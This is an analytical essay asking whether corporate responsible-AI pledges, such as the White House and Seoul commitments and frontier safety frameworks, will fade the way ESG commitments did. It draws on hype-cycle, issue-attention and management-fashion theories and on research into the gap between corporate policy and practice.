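# Will corporate responsible-AI commitments fade as ESG commitments did?

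## The two sets of commitments and the argument that links them

Large companies often make public commitments, or pledges, to do things the law doesn't require or to refrain from things it allows. Many of these commitments concern pollution, working conditions or how the company is run, and since about 2018 a growing number have concerned artificial intelligence (AI). In recent years companies have dropped or weakened some of the older commitments and now say less about others, and some observers expect the same to happen to the AI commitments.

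### Three labels

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is the oldest of the labels involved. The European Commission's *Renewed EU strategy 2011-14 for Corporate Social Responsibility* (2011) defined it as "the responsibility of enterprises for their impacts on society". The term usually means a company's voluntary social and environmental work, often prompted by a scandal. Nike appointed its first head of corporate responsibility, Maria Eitel, in 1998. Eitel recalls in *Corporate Responsibility in the Age of AI* that the firm had by then become the face of labour exploitation in developing countries. The United Nations Global Compact, launched in 2000, is a typical CSR pledge. Companies that sign it commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. About 1,000 firms signed within a couple of years, according to FaithInvest, a group for religious investors.

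ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the non-financial matters on which investors and ratings firms judge a company. The term comes from the UN Global Compact's *Who Cares Wins* (2004), a report that urged banks and fund managers to include these matters in their analysis. Twenty investment companies controlling $6 trillion endorsed the report, according to CSRwire's *Major Investment Houses Endorse Global Compact Initiative* (2004). Unlike corporate social responsibility (CSR), which concerns what a company owes society, ESG concerns what the company's conduct means for its shareholders. The Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero (GFANZ) made the largest ESG pledge at the Glasgow climate summit in November 2021. More than 450 financial firms with some $130 trillion in assets pledged to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050, according to the CFA Institute's *A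 New Focus for Investor Climate Commitments*.

Responsible AI is the set of principles, staff and procedures by which a company tries to keep its AI fair, safe, transparent and accountable. In July 2023, for example, seven companies promised the White House that they would develop watermarks or similar marks so that people can tell when a picture or recording is AI-made. Most of the seven were frontier developers, which build the most capable general models, but companies that only use AI make pledges too. In *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, Fowler (2026) reports that 48% of the 1,000 companies that the Thomson Reuters Foundation examined disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines, and that 71% of those with a strategy included principles such as ethical, safe or trustworthy AI.

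### The two waves

| Year | CSR and ESG | Responsible AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Nike appoints its first head of corporate responsibility | |
| 2000 | The UN Global Compact opens for signature | |
| 2004 | *Who Cares Wins* introduces the term ESG | |
| 2018 | | Google publishes its AI principles |
| 2021 | GFANZ members make their net-zero pledge in Glasgow | |
| 2023 | Mentions of ESG in US company reports appear to peak | Companies make the White House commitments; the first frontier safety framework appears |
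| 2024 | | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| 2025 | | Developers publish a batch of frameworks around the Paris summit |

The two waves of commitments barely overlap. Ioannou's *What the ESG backlash reveals* dates the peak of American companies' talk of ESG to the same year that the White House collected its first AI pledges.

Those pledges numbered eight. In the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), the companies promised to:

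1. test their models with insiders and outside experts who try to make them misbehave (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. guard unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft;
4. reward outsiders who find flaws;
5. mark AI-made audio and images;
6. report publicly what their models can and cannot do;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
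8. apply advanced AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

Whether a company kept its word depends partly on which models its promises covered. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a new model that only equalled GPT-4 was not covered. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the test for them to models more powerful than the company's own best. Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trace these rounds in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A later administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but no one cancelled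 the pledges.

The law firm Slaughter and May noticed at once that the text was loose. It observed that the companies already red-teamed their models before release, and that the text gave no detail about what the testing would involve or who would do it.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, were more definite. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents. Each framework must name thresholds at which a severe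 risk would be intolerable, explain how the company will keep risk below them, and state what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard suffices, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The same document states that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future". A signatory can therefore rewrite its framework without breaking the Seoul text, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons. It may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

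Several companies published frameworks around the Paris summit in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework.

### Five types of AI commitment

Responsible AI commitments differ greatly in how easily an outsider could catch a company breaking them. Principles are the loosest, because a statement that a company's AI will be fair or trustworthy rules out very little. Google's early motto "Don't Be Evil", which Eitel holds up as a model, is one such principle.

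A company that promises a dedicated team, such as an ethics board, a responsible-AI office or a safety research group, commits money and people. The White House text contains a weaker version, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" without naming a size or a budget. Disclosure promises oblige a company to publish something, such as a report on each major model's limits and test results. They are easy to check because outsiders can see whether the report exists. Ordinary companies are reluctant to make them. *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* (2024) drew on interviews with 28 listed companies, of which 40% had an internal responsible-AI policy and only 10% had published it.

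Some commitments ban certain uses, whether by the company or by its customers. Google's 2018 principles, for instance, listed weapons among the applications it would not pursue. A ban is clear, and the company gives up more revenue as the market for the banned use grows.

Only frontier developers make conditional commitments, which fill most of their safety frameworks. These take the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how these commitments work. The developer first defines a dangerous capability. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, one threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.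 The developer then tests its models for that capability, and applies stricter security and limits on use to any model that reaches the threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a "High" capability, and while the model is still in development for a "Critical" one. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development.

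Unlike most ESG pledges, this type of commitment may require little of the developer beyond testing for years, and then require much more all at once when a model crosses the threshold before the safeguard is ready.

### Four levels of fading

A commitment can fade in talk, when executives stop mentioning it; in text, when the company rewrites or deletes it; in staff and money, when the company cuts the people and budget behind it; and in practice, when the company stops doing what it promised.

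A company can talk less about a commitment and assign fewer people to it while still keeping it in writing and in practice. Suppose an invented insurer, Norvane Mutual, uses AI to sort claims. In 2023 it promises on its website that a person will review every claim the system rejects. The chief executive praises the policy in the annual letter, and a team of six looks after it. Three years later, the letter does not mention AI ethics and the team is down to two people. The promise is still on the website, and a person still reviews every rejected claim, because the engineers built that step into the software and nobody has had a reason to remove it.

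The reverse can happen as easily. Norvane might keep the team and the speeches while its reviewers, under pressure to clear a backlog, approve each rejection without opening the file. Scholars call this gap between what a company says and what it does "decoupling."

Anyone who measures only one level will misjudge the others. Ioannou, who studies corporate sustainability at London Business School, says that in 2025 many companies kept their ESG teams and work but talked about them less in public. This is usually called greenhushing, and it resembles the first version of Norvane. A change to the text can be just as hard to see if few people read it. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a 2024 forum post, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the developers' safety policies said or whether the companies followed them.

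### The argument

Spelled out in full, the argument from ESG to AI runs as follows.

1. ESG commitments faded.
2. They faded because attention to them fell and because dropping them cost companies little.
3. Responsible-AI commitments are like ESG commitments in the respects that matter.
4. Attention to responsible AI will fall.
5. So responsible-AI commitments will fade too.

Ioannou makes a version of the first two steps, arguing that some firms adopted the language of ESG because it was fashionable and capital was flowing, then backed away once the context had shifted. LSE (2026) likewise describes a "brief sense" at the Glasgow summit that society was lining up behind the climate goal, and says investors signed their GFANZ pledges in that mood. The fourth step relies on the idea that public interest rises and falls in cycles. The best-known version of this idea is the technology industry's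 "hype cycle".

The rest of the argument depends on the second premise, which is a claim about cause. If ESG pledges faded mainly because politicians attacked them, or because the targets proved harder to hit than expected, we could conclude little about AI pledges from a fall in attention to AI. The second premise also determines what "the respects that matter" are in the third: AI pledges must depend on attention to survive, and they must be easy to drop.

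"Faded" has to mean the same thing in the premise about ESG as in the conclusion about responsible AI. Evidence that companies talk less about ESG supports, at most, a forecast that they will talk less about responsible AI, not that they will stop testing their models. The conclusion could still be true even if the argument for it is bad. For example, a developer might abandon a safety pledge at the height of public interest because a rival was about to overtake it.

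### Who has drawn the comparison

*When Awareness Isn't Enough*, a practitioner's essay, makes the prediction most directly. The practitioner had hoped that the Covid lockdowns would turn awareness into lasting climate action, but then saw emissions rebound and ESG investment peak and decline, and fears the same sequence for AI.

Most others who make the comparison want to learn from ESG's troubles rather than forecast a repeat. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, climate-finance adviser Dan Firger describes a white paper that his firm based on dozens of interviews with people who built the main climate-finance initiatives. Firger blames the ESG backlash partly on mission creep, as frameworks expanded from financial risk to wider social and political issues, and partly on a confusing number of overlapping schemes. Firger therefore recommends arguing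 for responsible AI on financial grounds and working through financial regulators, but concedes that AI has no agreed measure comparable to greenhouse gas emissions for climate. Falling attention hardly figures in this account, so it gives little support to the second premise.

Eitel drew a different lesson from Nike, which overhauled its business because of both outside pressure and an internal will to change. In the summer of 2023, Eitel wrote that the White House pledges were too vague and that companies should commit to an action plan within 90 days, with painful fines for missing the deadline.

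A more practical dispute is whether companies should combine the two kinds of work. *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG* recommends embedding one in the other. In 2022, MIT Sloan Management Review asked 21 experts a similar question for *Should Organizations Link Responsible AI and Corporate Social Responsibility?*, and 11 favoured a link with CSR while five opposed it. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF worried that CSR priorities change as companies move from issue to issue, while responsible AI needs a permanent place at the core of the organisation. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore recalled an old complaint that CSR put accountability in the marketing department instead of with the lawyers.

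In the accompanying survey of companies with revenues of at least $100 million, 90% of respondents reported some link between their responsible-AI and CSR efforts, though only 23% called it a great one. Because of this link, what happens to ESG may affect responsible AI directly, whether or not the analogy between them holds. Where one office runs both programmes, a cut aimed at sustainability can also end or shrink the AI work, even if nobody has lost interest in AI.

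In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) look instead to aviation and nuclear power, where they found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety.

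## Attention cycles and what they predict

The comparison with ESG holds only if attention to responsible AI falls. Three established theories give reason to expect this, because each predicts that interest drops after a peak. The research firm Gartner developed one for new technologies, the economist Anthony Downs another for public problems, and the management scholar Eric Abrahamson a third for business techniques. The theories differ on what happens after the drop, which matters more for a company's pledge than the drop itself.

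### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner introduced the hype cycle in 1995. It is a curve of how visible a technology is over time, and Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, divide it into five phases:

1. Technology trigger: a breakthrough or public demonstration draws publicity, usually before anyone has a usable product.
2. Peak of inflated expectations: the media promote the technology and start-ups crowd in, but most companies only look.
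3. Trough of disillusionment: early products disappoint, some trials fail publicly, and the press loses interest.
4. Slope of enlightenment: suppliers release better versions, and users learn what the technology is good for.
5. Plateau of productivity: mainstream use begins, at roughly 30% of the intended users.

Recovery comes from work done out of the public eye, as some customers keep running trials during the trough and suppliers fix the faults that the trials reveal. Media speculation drives the first rise in interest, while better performance and growing use drive the second. Linden and Fenn estimate that most technologies take five to eight years to travel the curve, though the fastest take two and the slowest up to twenty. Interest drops again once millions of people use the technology, because it is no longer news.

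Linden and Fenn also describe technologies that don't follow the usual curve. A "ghost" works but finds too few buyers, and stays in the trough until it becomes obsolete or is built into another product. A "phoenix" moves repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment, and their 2003 examples include artificial intelligence. Because the theory allows these exceptions and such a wide range of speeds, almost no technology's history could prove it wrong.

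We can still count how many technologies recover. Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual charts in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended his work, tracing dozens of technologies that Gartner had placed on its curve. Perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not rise again. If rising again means reaching widespread use, the two estimates together imply that only about half of the technologies entered the trough at all. Cloud computing, for instance, spread without a bust, while home 3D printing went bust and did not revive.

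Academic studies have mostly been critical of the curve as well. *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that the pattern of hype varies a lot between fields. But a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies found that most passed through all five stages, according to *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025).

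The Economist's figures are rough, but their main flaw should bias them in favour of Gartner's hype cycle. They rely on Gartner's own analysts, who decide by consensus where each technology sits and, in the early phases, judge more by the amount of hype than by the technology's maturity. Analysts who expect a trough will tend to see one, yet even by their placements, few technologies completed the cycle.

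On these numbers, a heavily promoted technology has about an even chance of falling into the trough and, if it does, is somewhat more likely than not to stay there. This is weak evidence for any forecast, and weaker still for forecasts about pledges. A technology recovers when a better version attracts paying customers, but most pledges have no customers waiting for an improved version, so they largely lack this way to recover.

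### Downs's issue-attention cycle

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage cycle of public attention. Downs was writing about Americans, whose interest in pollution had surged within a few years while pollution had changed much less. In the first, pre-problem stage, conditions are already bad, but only experts and interest groups care. In the second, people become alarmed after a dramatic event, but are euphorically confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third, they realise what a solution would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Smog, for example, comes from cars that millions of people want to drive. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people lose heart, others avoid the subject or get bored, and a newer problem takes its place. In the fifth, post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention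 apart from occasional revivals.

Unlike Gartner's curve, Downs's cycle has no second climb. But Downs thought that periods of high interest have lasting effects, because governments set up agencies, programmes and policies that "almost always persist" after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created in the 1960s for the War on Poverty and was still running in 1972, though on far less money than its task required. Congress replaced the Office in 1975, but some programmes it had started, such as Head Start for young children, continued in other departments.

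*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) checked part of Downs's theory against the record of American federal organisations. Organisational activity peaked during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. This fits Downs's claim that governments build institutions when interest is high, but it doesn't show how long the institutions last.

Opinion polling suggests that public support for a cause can last after attention to it fades. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that people had largely stopped naming pollution when asked for the country's biggest problems, but that support for environmental protection had lasted.

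Downs also limited the theory to problems that cause serious suffering only for a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. Some of the harms that responsible-AI programmes address fit this description well. A biased hiring tool, for example, hurts a minority of applicants, saves employers money and isn't exciting to watch or read about. The catastrophic risks in frontier safety frameworks fit less well, since they threaten the majority too and are easy to dramatise, though a catastrophe that hasn't happened causes no daily suffering to keep people thinking about it. Overall, Downs's conditions give more reason to expect a lasting loss of interest in ordinary companies' AI ethics than in frontier developers' safety pledges.

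### Abrahamson's management fashion

According to *Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996), a business technique becomes popular only if people promote it. Abrahamson calls these people fashion setters, and they include consultants, business schools and the business press. They spread a short-lived collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of rational management. They also compete with one another, and a business school that is slow to promote the next technique looks like a laggard.

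Managers are under similar pressure. Aksom explains that, according to the theory, organisations must appear to keep improving, so a firm that sticks with old techniques seems backward and risks losing support. A technique can therefore go out of fashion only because it is no longer new, even in firms where it works.

Abrahamson and Fairchild followed one such technique, quality circles, in an article also titled *Management Fashion* (1999). Quality circles were small groups of workers who met to solve problems in their own part of production. Writing about them was emotional and uncritical as interest rose, then became calmer and more qualified as interest fell. The timing of each wave depended partly on when its promoters started and stopped promoting. Abrahamson and Eisenman note in *Employee-management Techniques* (2008) that criticism of a technique eventually dies away along with the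 praise.

Fashion theory alone doesn't fully explain which practices remain after a fashion passes. Aksom contrasts it with institutional theory, which explains how practices survive once organisations treat them as normal. Together, the two theories suggest that talk about a technique can collapse while the technique continues wherever it has become routine. At Norvane Mutual, the invented insurer whose engineers built human review into the claims software, the review would continue after the fashion for AI ethics had passed.

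Ioannou thinks some firms adopted the language of ESG because it was fashionable, a view close to Abrahamson's. If the same is true of responsible AI, an early sign of decline would be consultants and conference organisers moving to other topics, well before any company edits its principles.

### Where the predictions differ

The table applies each theory to a company's responsible-AI programme some years after interest has peaked.

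| Level | Hype cycle | Issue-attention cycle | Management fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Recovers in part, then falls again as the work becomes routine | Stays low, with occasional revivals | Collapses, criticism included |
| Staff and money | Grow again as methods improve | Offices created at the peak survive on modest budgets | Move to the next technique |
| Practice | Spreads after the trough | Continues where an institution supports it | Continues where it has become routine |

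If companies talked less about responsible AI, that would fit all three theories, so we would have to look at staff and practice to tell which is right. A pessimist about AI pledges would need a theory implying that practice must end when attention falls, and none of the three does.

Downs's optimism about institutions may not apply to companies. Abolishing a federal agency established by statute takes a political fight, whereas a corporate ethics board usually lasts only as long as senior executives want it to.

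The table leaves out the text of a pledge because none of the theories deals with it. Low attention might even make a company less likely to change the text, since rewriting a public promise takes work and may bring back reporters who had forgotten it.

### Hype about AI and attention to AI ethics

Enthusiasm for AI and attention to its ethics can move in opposite directions. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) called ethics "arguably the hottest product in Silicon Valley's hype cycle today." Yet according to The Economist, research interest in AI was still declining in 2020 and rose again only with generative AI, which produces text and images.

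Metcalf and colleagues trace the boom in tech ethics to scandals rather than new products. The scandals included Cambridge Analytica's role in the 2016 American election and racial bias in facial recognition. They interviewed 17 people at large technology companies, most of whom had some responsibility for ethics. Nearly all of them named outside pressure as a main reason their roles existed. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot.

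This gives some support to the idea that responsible-AI work depends on attention, at least for its staff and funding. If outside pressure created the jobs, losing that pressure might end them. But the interviews cover how the jobs began, and a company may keep a job for reasons unrelated to why it was created, such as a lawyer's worry about liability.

Later reports of an AI "trough" are only about the technology. In The Economist's *Welcome to the AI trough of disillusionment*, Gartner's John Lovelock says many company bosses were sliding into it because AI was slow to change their operations. Use was still growing elsewhere, and ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled since February, to about 800 million. Esade's *Has the AI hype peaked?* reports research suggesting that the trough may be shallower than many people expected.

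We can't tell from any of this which way interest in AI ethics was moving. A disappointed boss might cut the AI budget and the ethics team with it, or worry more about the mistakes the company's AI makes.

### How to test whether falling attention is the cause

If companies' AI commitments faded because attention fell, attention must have fallen first. Peters and Hogwood's finding suggests that the gap may be short, at least if companies behave like federal agencies, so a researcher would need dates to the month, not just the year. A company that closes its safety team while press coverage is still rising has some other reason. Reporters could also lose interest because companies have stopped doing anything newsworthy, in which case the fading commitments would have caused the drop in attention.

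Even if attention falls before commitments fade, something else could be causing both. A recession, for example, could reduce newspaper coverage and ethics budgets. The researcher therefore needs a comparison group of similar companies for which attention did not fall. Norvane's team shrank from six people to two as the press lost interest. A hypothetical second insurer, Castrel Life, operates in a country where newspapers kept reporting on AI claims decisions, and its team shrank from six to three. Since Castrel lost three posts without a fall in attention, falling attention would explain only about one of the four that Norvane lost.

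The researcher also has to choose the measure of attention in advance. News articles, web searches, polls and investors' questions can all measure attention, and anyone who chooses among them afterwards will probably find one that fell at the right time. The environmental polls gave opposite impressions depending on the question. Mentions in companies' own reports are a particularly poor measure because talking less about a pledge is itself a form of fading, so using it to explain the fading would be circular.

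A test of either theory needs a time limit as much as it needs a measure of attention. Downs let the stages vary in length, and Gartner's curve can take from two to twenty years, so without a limit a believer in either theory can keep saying that the fall is still to come. For a fair test, a researcher might commit in advance to counting articles on AI ethics in five named newspapers and treating a drop of half within three years as a loss of attention. If companies weakened their pledges without such a drop, loss of attention would not explain the change in those pledges.

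## Decoupling between a pledge and a company's practice

To test whether commitments fade when attention falls, we need to know what companies were doing while attention was high. Even then, companies don't act on some of their pledges. A company may later drop such a pledge from its speeches and website, but the pledge can't fade in practice if the company never carried it out. Scholars have studied this gap between pledges and practice, called decoupling, since the 1970s.

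### Why organisations adopt policies they don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many rules, offices and programmes because society regards them as proper, even though they do little to coordinate work. Adopting these structures brings organisations legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not it makes the work more efficient. For instance, when pollution became a public concern and professions and laws developed around it, organisations added environmental programmes and hired the relevant professionals.

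General rules often fit particular work badly. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even if hardly anyone boards. An organisation could refuse the rules, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't suit its work, or promise to reform. Each option has a drawback, and promising reform implies that the present arrangements are not good enough. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations instead keep the structure but let their actual work differ from it. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and inspect as little as possible, while people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

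On this account, a decoupled policy can last a long time because hardly anyone checks it and it takes little effort to keep. If outsiders stopped valuing the policy, the organisation would lose its main reason for having it, which is close to the point about attention in the argument from ESG to AI. But the organisation's work would carry on much as before, since the policy never governed it.

Meyer and Rowan also expected decoupling to be worst where outsiders can't judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but few people can tell how much a school has taught its students. They argued from examples, many from schools and hospitals, and did not measure how often decoupling happens.

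### Plans that companies announced and never used

James Westphal and Edward Zajac measured this decoupling in large American companies. They began with long-term incentive plans, which reward a chief executive for meeting profit targets over three to six years. Investors in the 1980s wanted such plans, but many chief executives had reason to oppose them because the plans put their pay at risk. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), Westphal and Zajac followed 570 of the largest companies over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan but made little or no use of it. This was most common where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than late adopters, who may have wanted mainly to look respectable.

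*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) examined 197 plans that companies adopted between 1985 and 1991. Companies never made an award under 102 of them (52%). Share prices rose anyway. The table gives the average gain, beyond what the market would predict, over the two days around when companies mailed the announcement to shareholders.

| How the company presented the plan | Plans it used | Plans it never used |
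|---|---|---|
| As a way to align the chief executive's interests with shareholders' | 2.15% | 2.83% |
| Without that explanation | 1.44% | 1.37% |
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |

The choice of words thus affected the share price more than whether the company ever paid anyone under the plan. The gains did not disappear over the following year, even though investors could have noticed by then that no awards had been made public.

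Unused plans also seem to have made other reforms less likely. Many investors at the time wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and board chair. By the study's estimates, a company's odds of splitting the two jobs in a given year were about 56% lower if it had adopted an incentive plan in the previous three years but not used it. Other differences between the companies may explain part of this gap, but the gap suggests that an empty promise can do harm by taking the place of a real change.

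Every company that used its incentive plan began in the year it adopted the plan, so the gap between adoption and use was there from the beginning. Anyone who looked only at the end of the period could easily have mistaken that gap for decline. Suppose 100 companies sign a pledge and 52 never act on it, as with the incentive plans. If 40 of the other 48 still keep their word six years later, a survey will find 60 companies that are not doing what they promised, but only eight of those will have kept the pledge and then stopped.

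*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) found the same behaviour in share buybacks, in which a company promises to return cash to investors by purchasing its own shares. A buyback plan states how many shares the company may buy but not when, so a company that buys none has not strictly broken its promise. Among the 412 companies studied, those with a plan bought only 9% of the shares available under it in an average year. Companies bought fewer if they had a powerful chief executive, if their directors also sat on the boards of other firms that had left their plans unused, or if they had themselves left an incentive plan unused before. Executives apparently learned, from their own experience and from one another, that they could announce a plan without carrying it out.

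These promises to shareholders were about money, and the people who had to carry them out stood to lose by doing so. Senior executives may be less resistant to a promise to test software for bias. But many ESG and AI pledges share the conditions that made it easy to do nothing: outside pressure, an announcement that takes little effort, and little checking afterwards.

### Keeping the policy and missing the aim

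A company can also keep a promise without achieving the promise's purpose. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished policy–practice decoupling, in which a company doesn't follow its policy, from means–ends decoupling, in which it follows the policy but the policy doesn't serve its purpose. They considered means–ends decoupling more common and more consequential, because growing demands for accountability push companies to follow their policies, whether or not those policies work.

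Reviewers at Norvane Mutual, the invented insurer, who approve rejections without opening the files are an example of the first kind of decoupling. If they read every file carefully but see only the data the software used, and so repeat its mistakes, Norvane has kept its promise of human review but its customers are no better off.

Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complicated, keep them in a state of constant reform and draw resources away from their main goals. This differs from fading because the staff and budget may grow for years, with more audits and reports, while the company gets no closer to the result it claims to seek. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, discuss how the management scholar Frank Wijen applied the distinction to social and environmental standards. The risk is greatest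 where it is hard to observe what companies do or to trace how it affects the outcome.

### Greenwashing, honest failure and open withdrawal

Writers often use "decoupling" for several kinds of disappointment with different causes. Greenwashing is a claim that makes a company's record look better than it is. *Decoupling in Sustainability Reporting* (Cepêda, Monteiro and Aibar-Guzmán, 2025), a review of 74 articles, treats greenwashing as one of decoupling's two main forms. The other is brownwashing, in which a company reports little of its good performance, much as in greenhushing. But a company can decouple without misleading anyone, for instance by publishing a policy next to figures that show the company isn't following it.

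It can be hard to tell whether a company's practice contradicts its pledge. According to *ESG Policy–Practice Decoupling* (2025), investors complained to the Ontario Securities Commission about five banks that had promised to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions but kept investing in companies whose emissions were rising. If a bank's promise covered the emissions it finances, its investments contradicted its policy. If the promise covered only the bank's own buildings and vehicles, the bank may have kept it, and the complaint is about the impression the promise gave.

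Decoupling differs from honest failure, in which the company tried to keep its pledge. Intentions are hard to establish from outside, so Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, conducted 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that companies under identical pressure decoupled for different reasons. Where managers knew much more than outsiders, they decoupled deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. Where different groups made conflicting demands, a gap between pledge and practice emerged without anyone planning it, and its size depended on how far managers agreed about what outsiders wanted. Decoupling therefore doesn't require bad faith, although Cepêda and colleagues include "a form of calculated deception" among the definitions in use.

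Human Rights Watch reported in 2024 that General Motors, Tesla, Toyota and Volkswagen had not met their commitments to reduce the use of Uyghur forced labour in their aluminium supply chains. Such a failure could be honest, if a manufacturer spent heavily on tracing its metal and still couldn't find the source, or it could be decoupling, if the manufacturer preferred not to look. The published report would be much the same in either case, so an outsider would need to see budgets and correspondence with suppliers to tell which had happened.

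When a company openly withdraws a pledge, it also ends the gap between the pledge and its practice. Cases where a company drops a pledge quietly are harder to judge. Suppose Norvane's reviewers stop opening files in 2026, and in 2028 someone deletes the promise of human review from the website without an announcement. Norvane is decoupled for those two years. After that, it has no policy to depart from, but customers who remember the promise haven't been told it is gone. The same problem arises when a climate target's end date passes and the company says nothing.

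### Scoring the gap

To study decoupling across many companies, researchers need a score for each one. A simple method is to rank the companies by how much they disclose about ESG matters, rank them again by how well they perform, and subtract the second percentile rank from the first. A company at the 90th percentile for disclosure and the 40th for performance scores 50. A negative score means that the company performs better than its reporting suggests.

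Such a score is easy to calculate but leaves out a good deal:

- It is relative. If every company in the sample cut its pollution by half, no score would change.
- Disclosure is not the same as promising. A company that reports its failures in detail will rank high for disclosure and low for performance, and so look like a hypocrite.
- One total hides where the gap lies. A company might publish mostly about water and do badly mostly on wages.
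- It contains nothing about intent, and nothing about whether the gap is new or has always been there.

The score can also improve when a company discloses less. If the company at the 90th percentile for disclosure stops publishing most of its data and drops to the 45th, its gap shrinks from 50 points to five, although it pollutes as much as before. A researcher who relied on this score alone during a retreat from ESG would wrongly conclude that companies were becoming more sincere.

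The performance rank may also partly measure disclosure. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) cites research showing that commercial ESG ratings mainly track how much companies disclose, not their emissions or legal compliance. If so, subtracting one rank from the other partly cancels out disclosure, and the method will miss some of the worst cases.

*ESG Policy–Practice Decoupling*, by two researchers at HEC Montréal, compares companies' internal actions, such as changes to how they operate, with their external actions, which seek the approval of outsiders, to avoid relying on a single overall rating. The researchers reviewed 633 items in a commercial database and sorted the 151 they kept into these two categories. They compared the two for environmental and social matters at 1,323 American companies from 2016 to 2022, and more than 80% showed a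 mismatch. That figure probably overstates the problem, since a company can show a mismatch without seriously breaking its word. It also depends on what companies report about themselves, and some items record only whether a company "claims" to do something.

In the later years of the same data, companies gave priority to internal actions over efforts to win outside approval. We would expect the opposite if ESG were turning into mere talk. The trend also fits Ioannou's observation that many companies kept up the work while talking about it less.

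### What happens when fewer people are watching

If falling attention causes companies to neglect their pledges, the gap between what they say and what they do should grow when outsiders pay less attention. This is hard to test because investors may pay less attention because of something the company did. *Influence of distracted mutual fund investors on corporate ESG decoupling* (Liu, Li and Meng, 2023) addresses this problem by looking at shocks elsewhere in the portfolios of the mutual funds that owned the companies. A fund manager dealing with trouble in one holding has less time to watch the others, for reasons unrelated to them. The study covers companies in the CSI 300, an index of large firms listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, between 2017 and 2019.

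Companies whose investors were distracted in this way took more external than internal ESG action, which widened the gap between the two. This is some of the better evidence that attention affects what companies do, because the distraction came from outside the companies. But the study covers three years and one country's largest companies, and it concerns the attention of professional investors. Liu and colleagues concluded that the funds influenced companies through the threat of selling their shares and not by arguing with managers, and newspaper readers can't make that threat.

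The result also doesn't fit well with the usual story of fading, in which companies first stop talking about their commitments. Here, talk increased relative to action. One explanation is that people who pay attention both want promises and are willing to check them. A distracted fund manager still likes to see a good ESG report but doesn't read it closely, so the company has reason to keep reporting and can do less without being noticed. If the public lost interest in the subject altogether, people would stop wanting promises too, and we would expect companies to talk less as well. The study covers only distraction, so it doesn't show what follows a general loss of interest.

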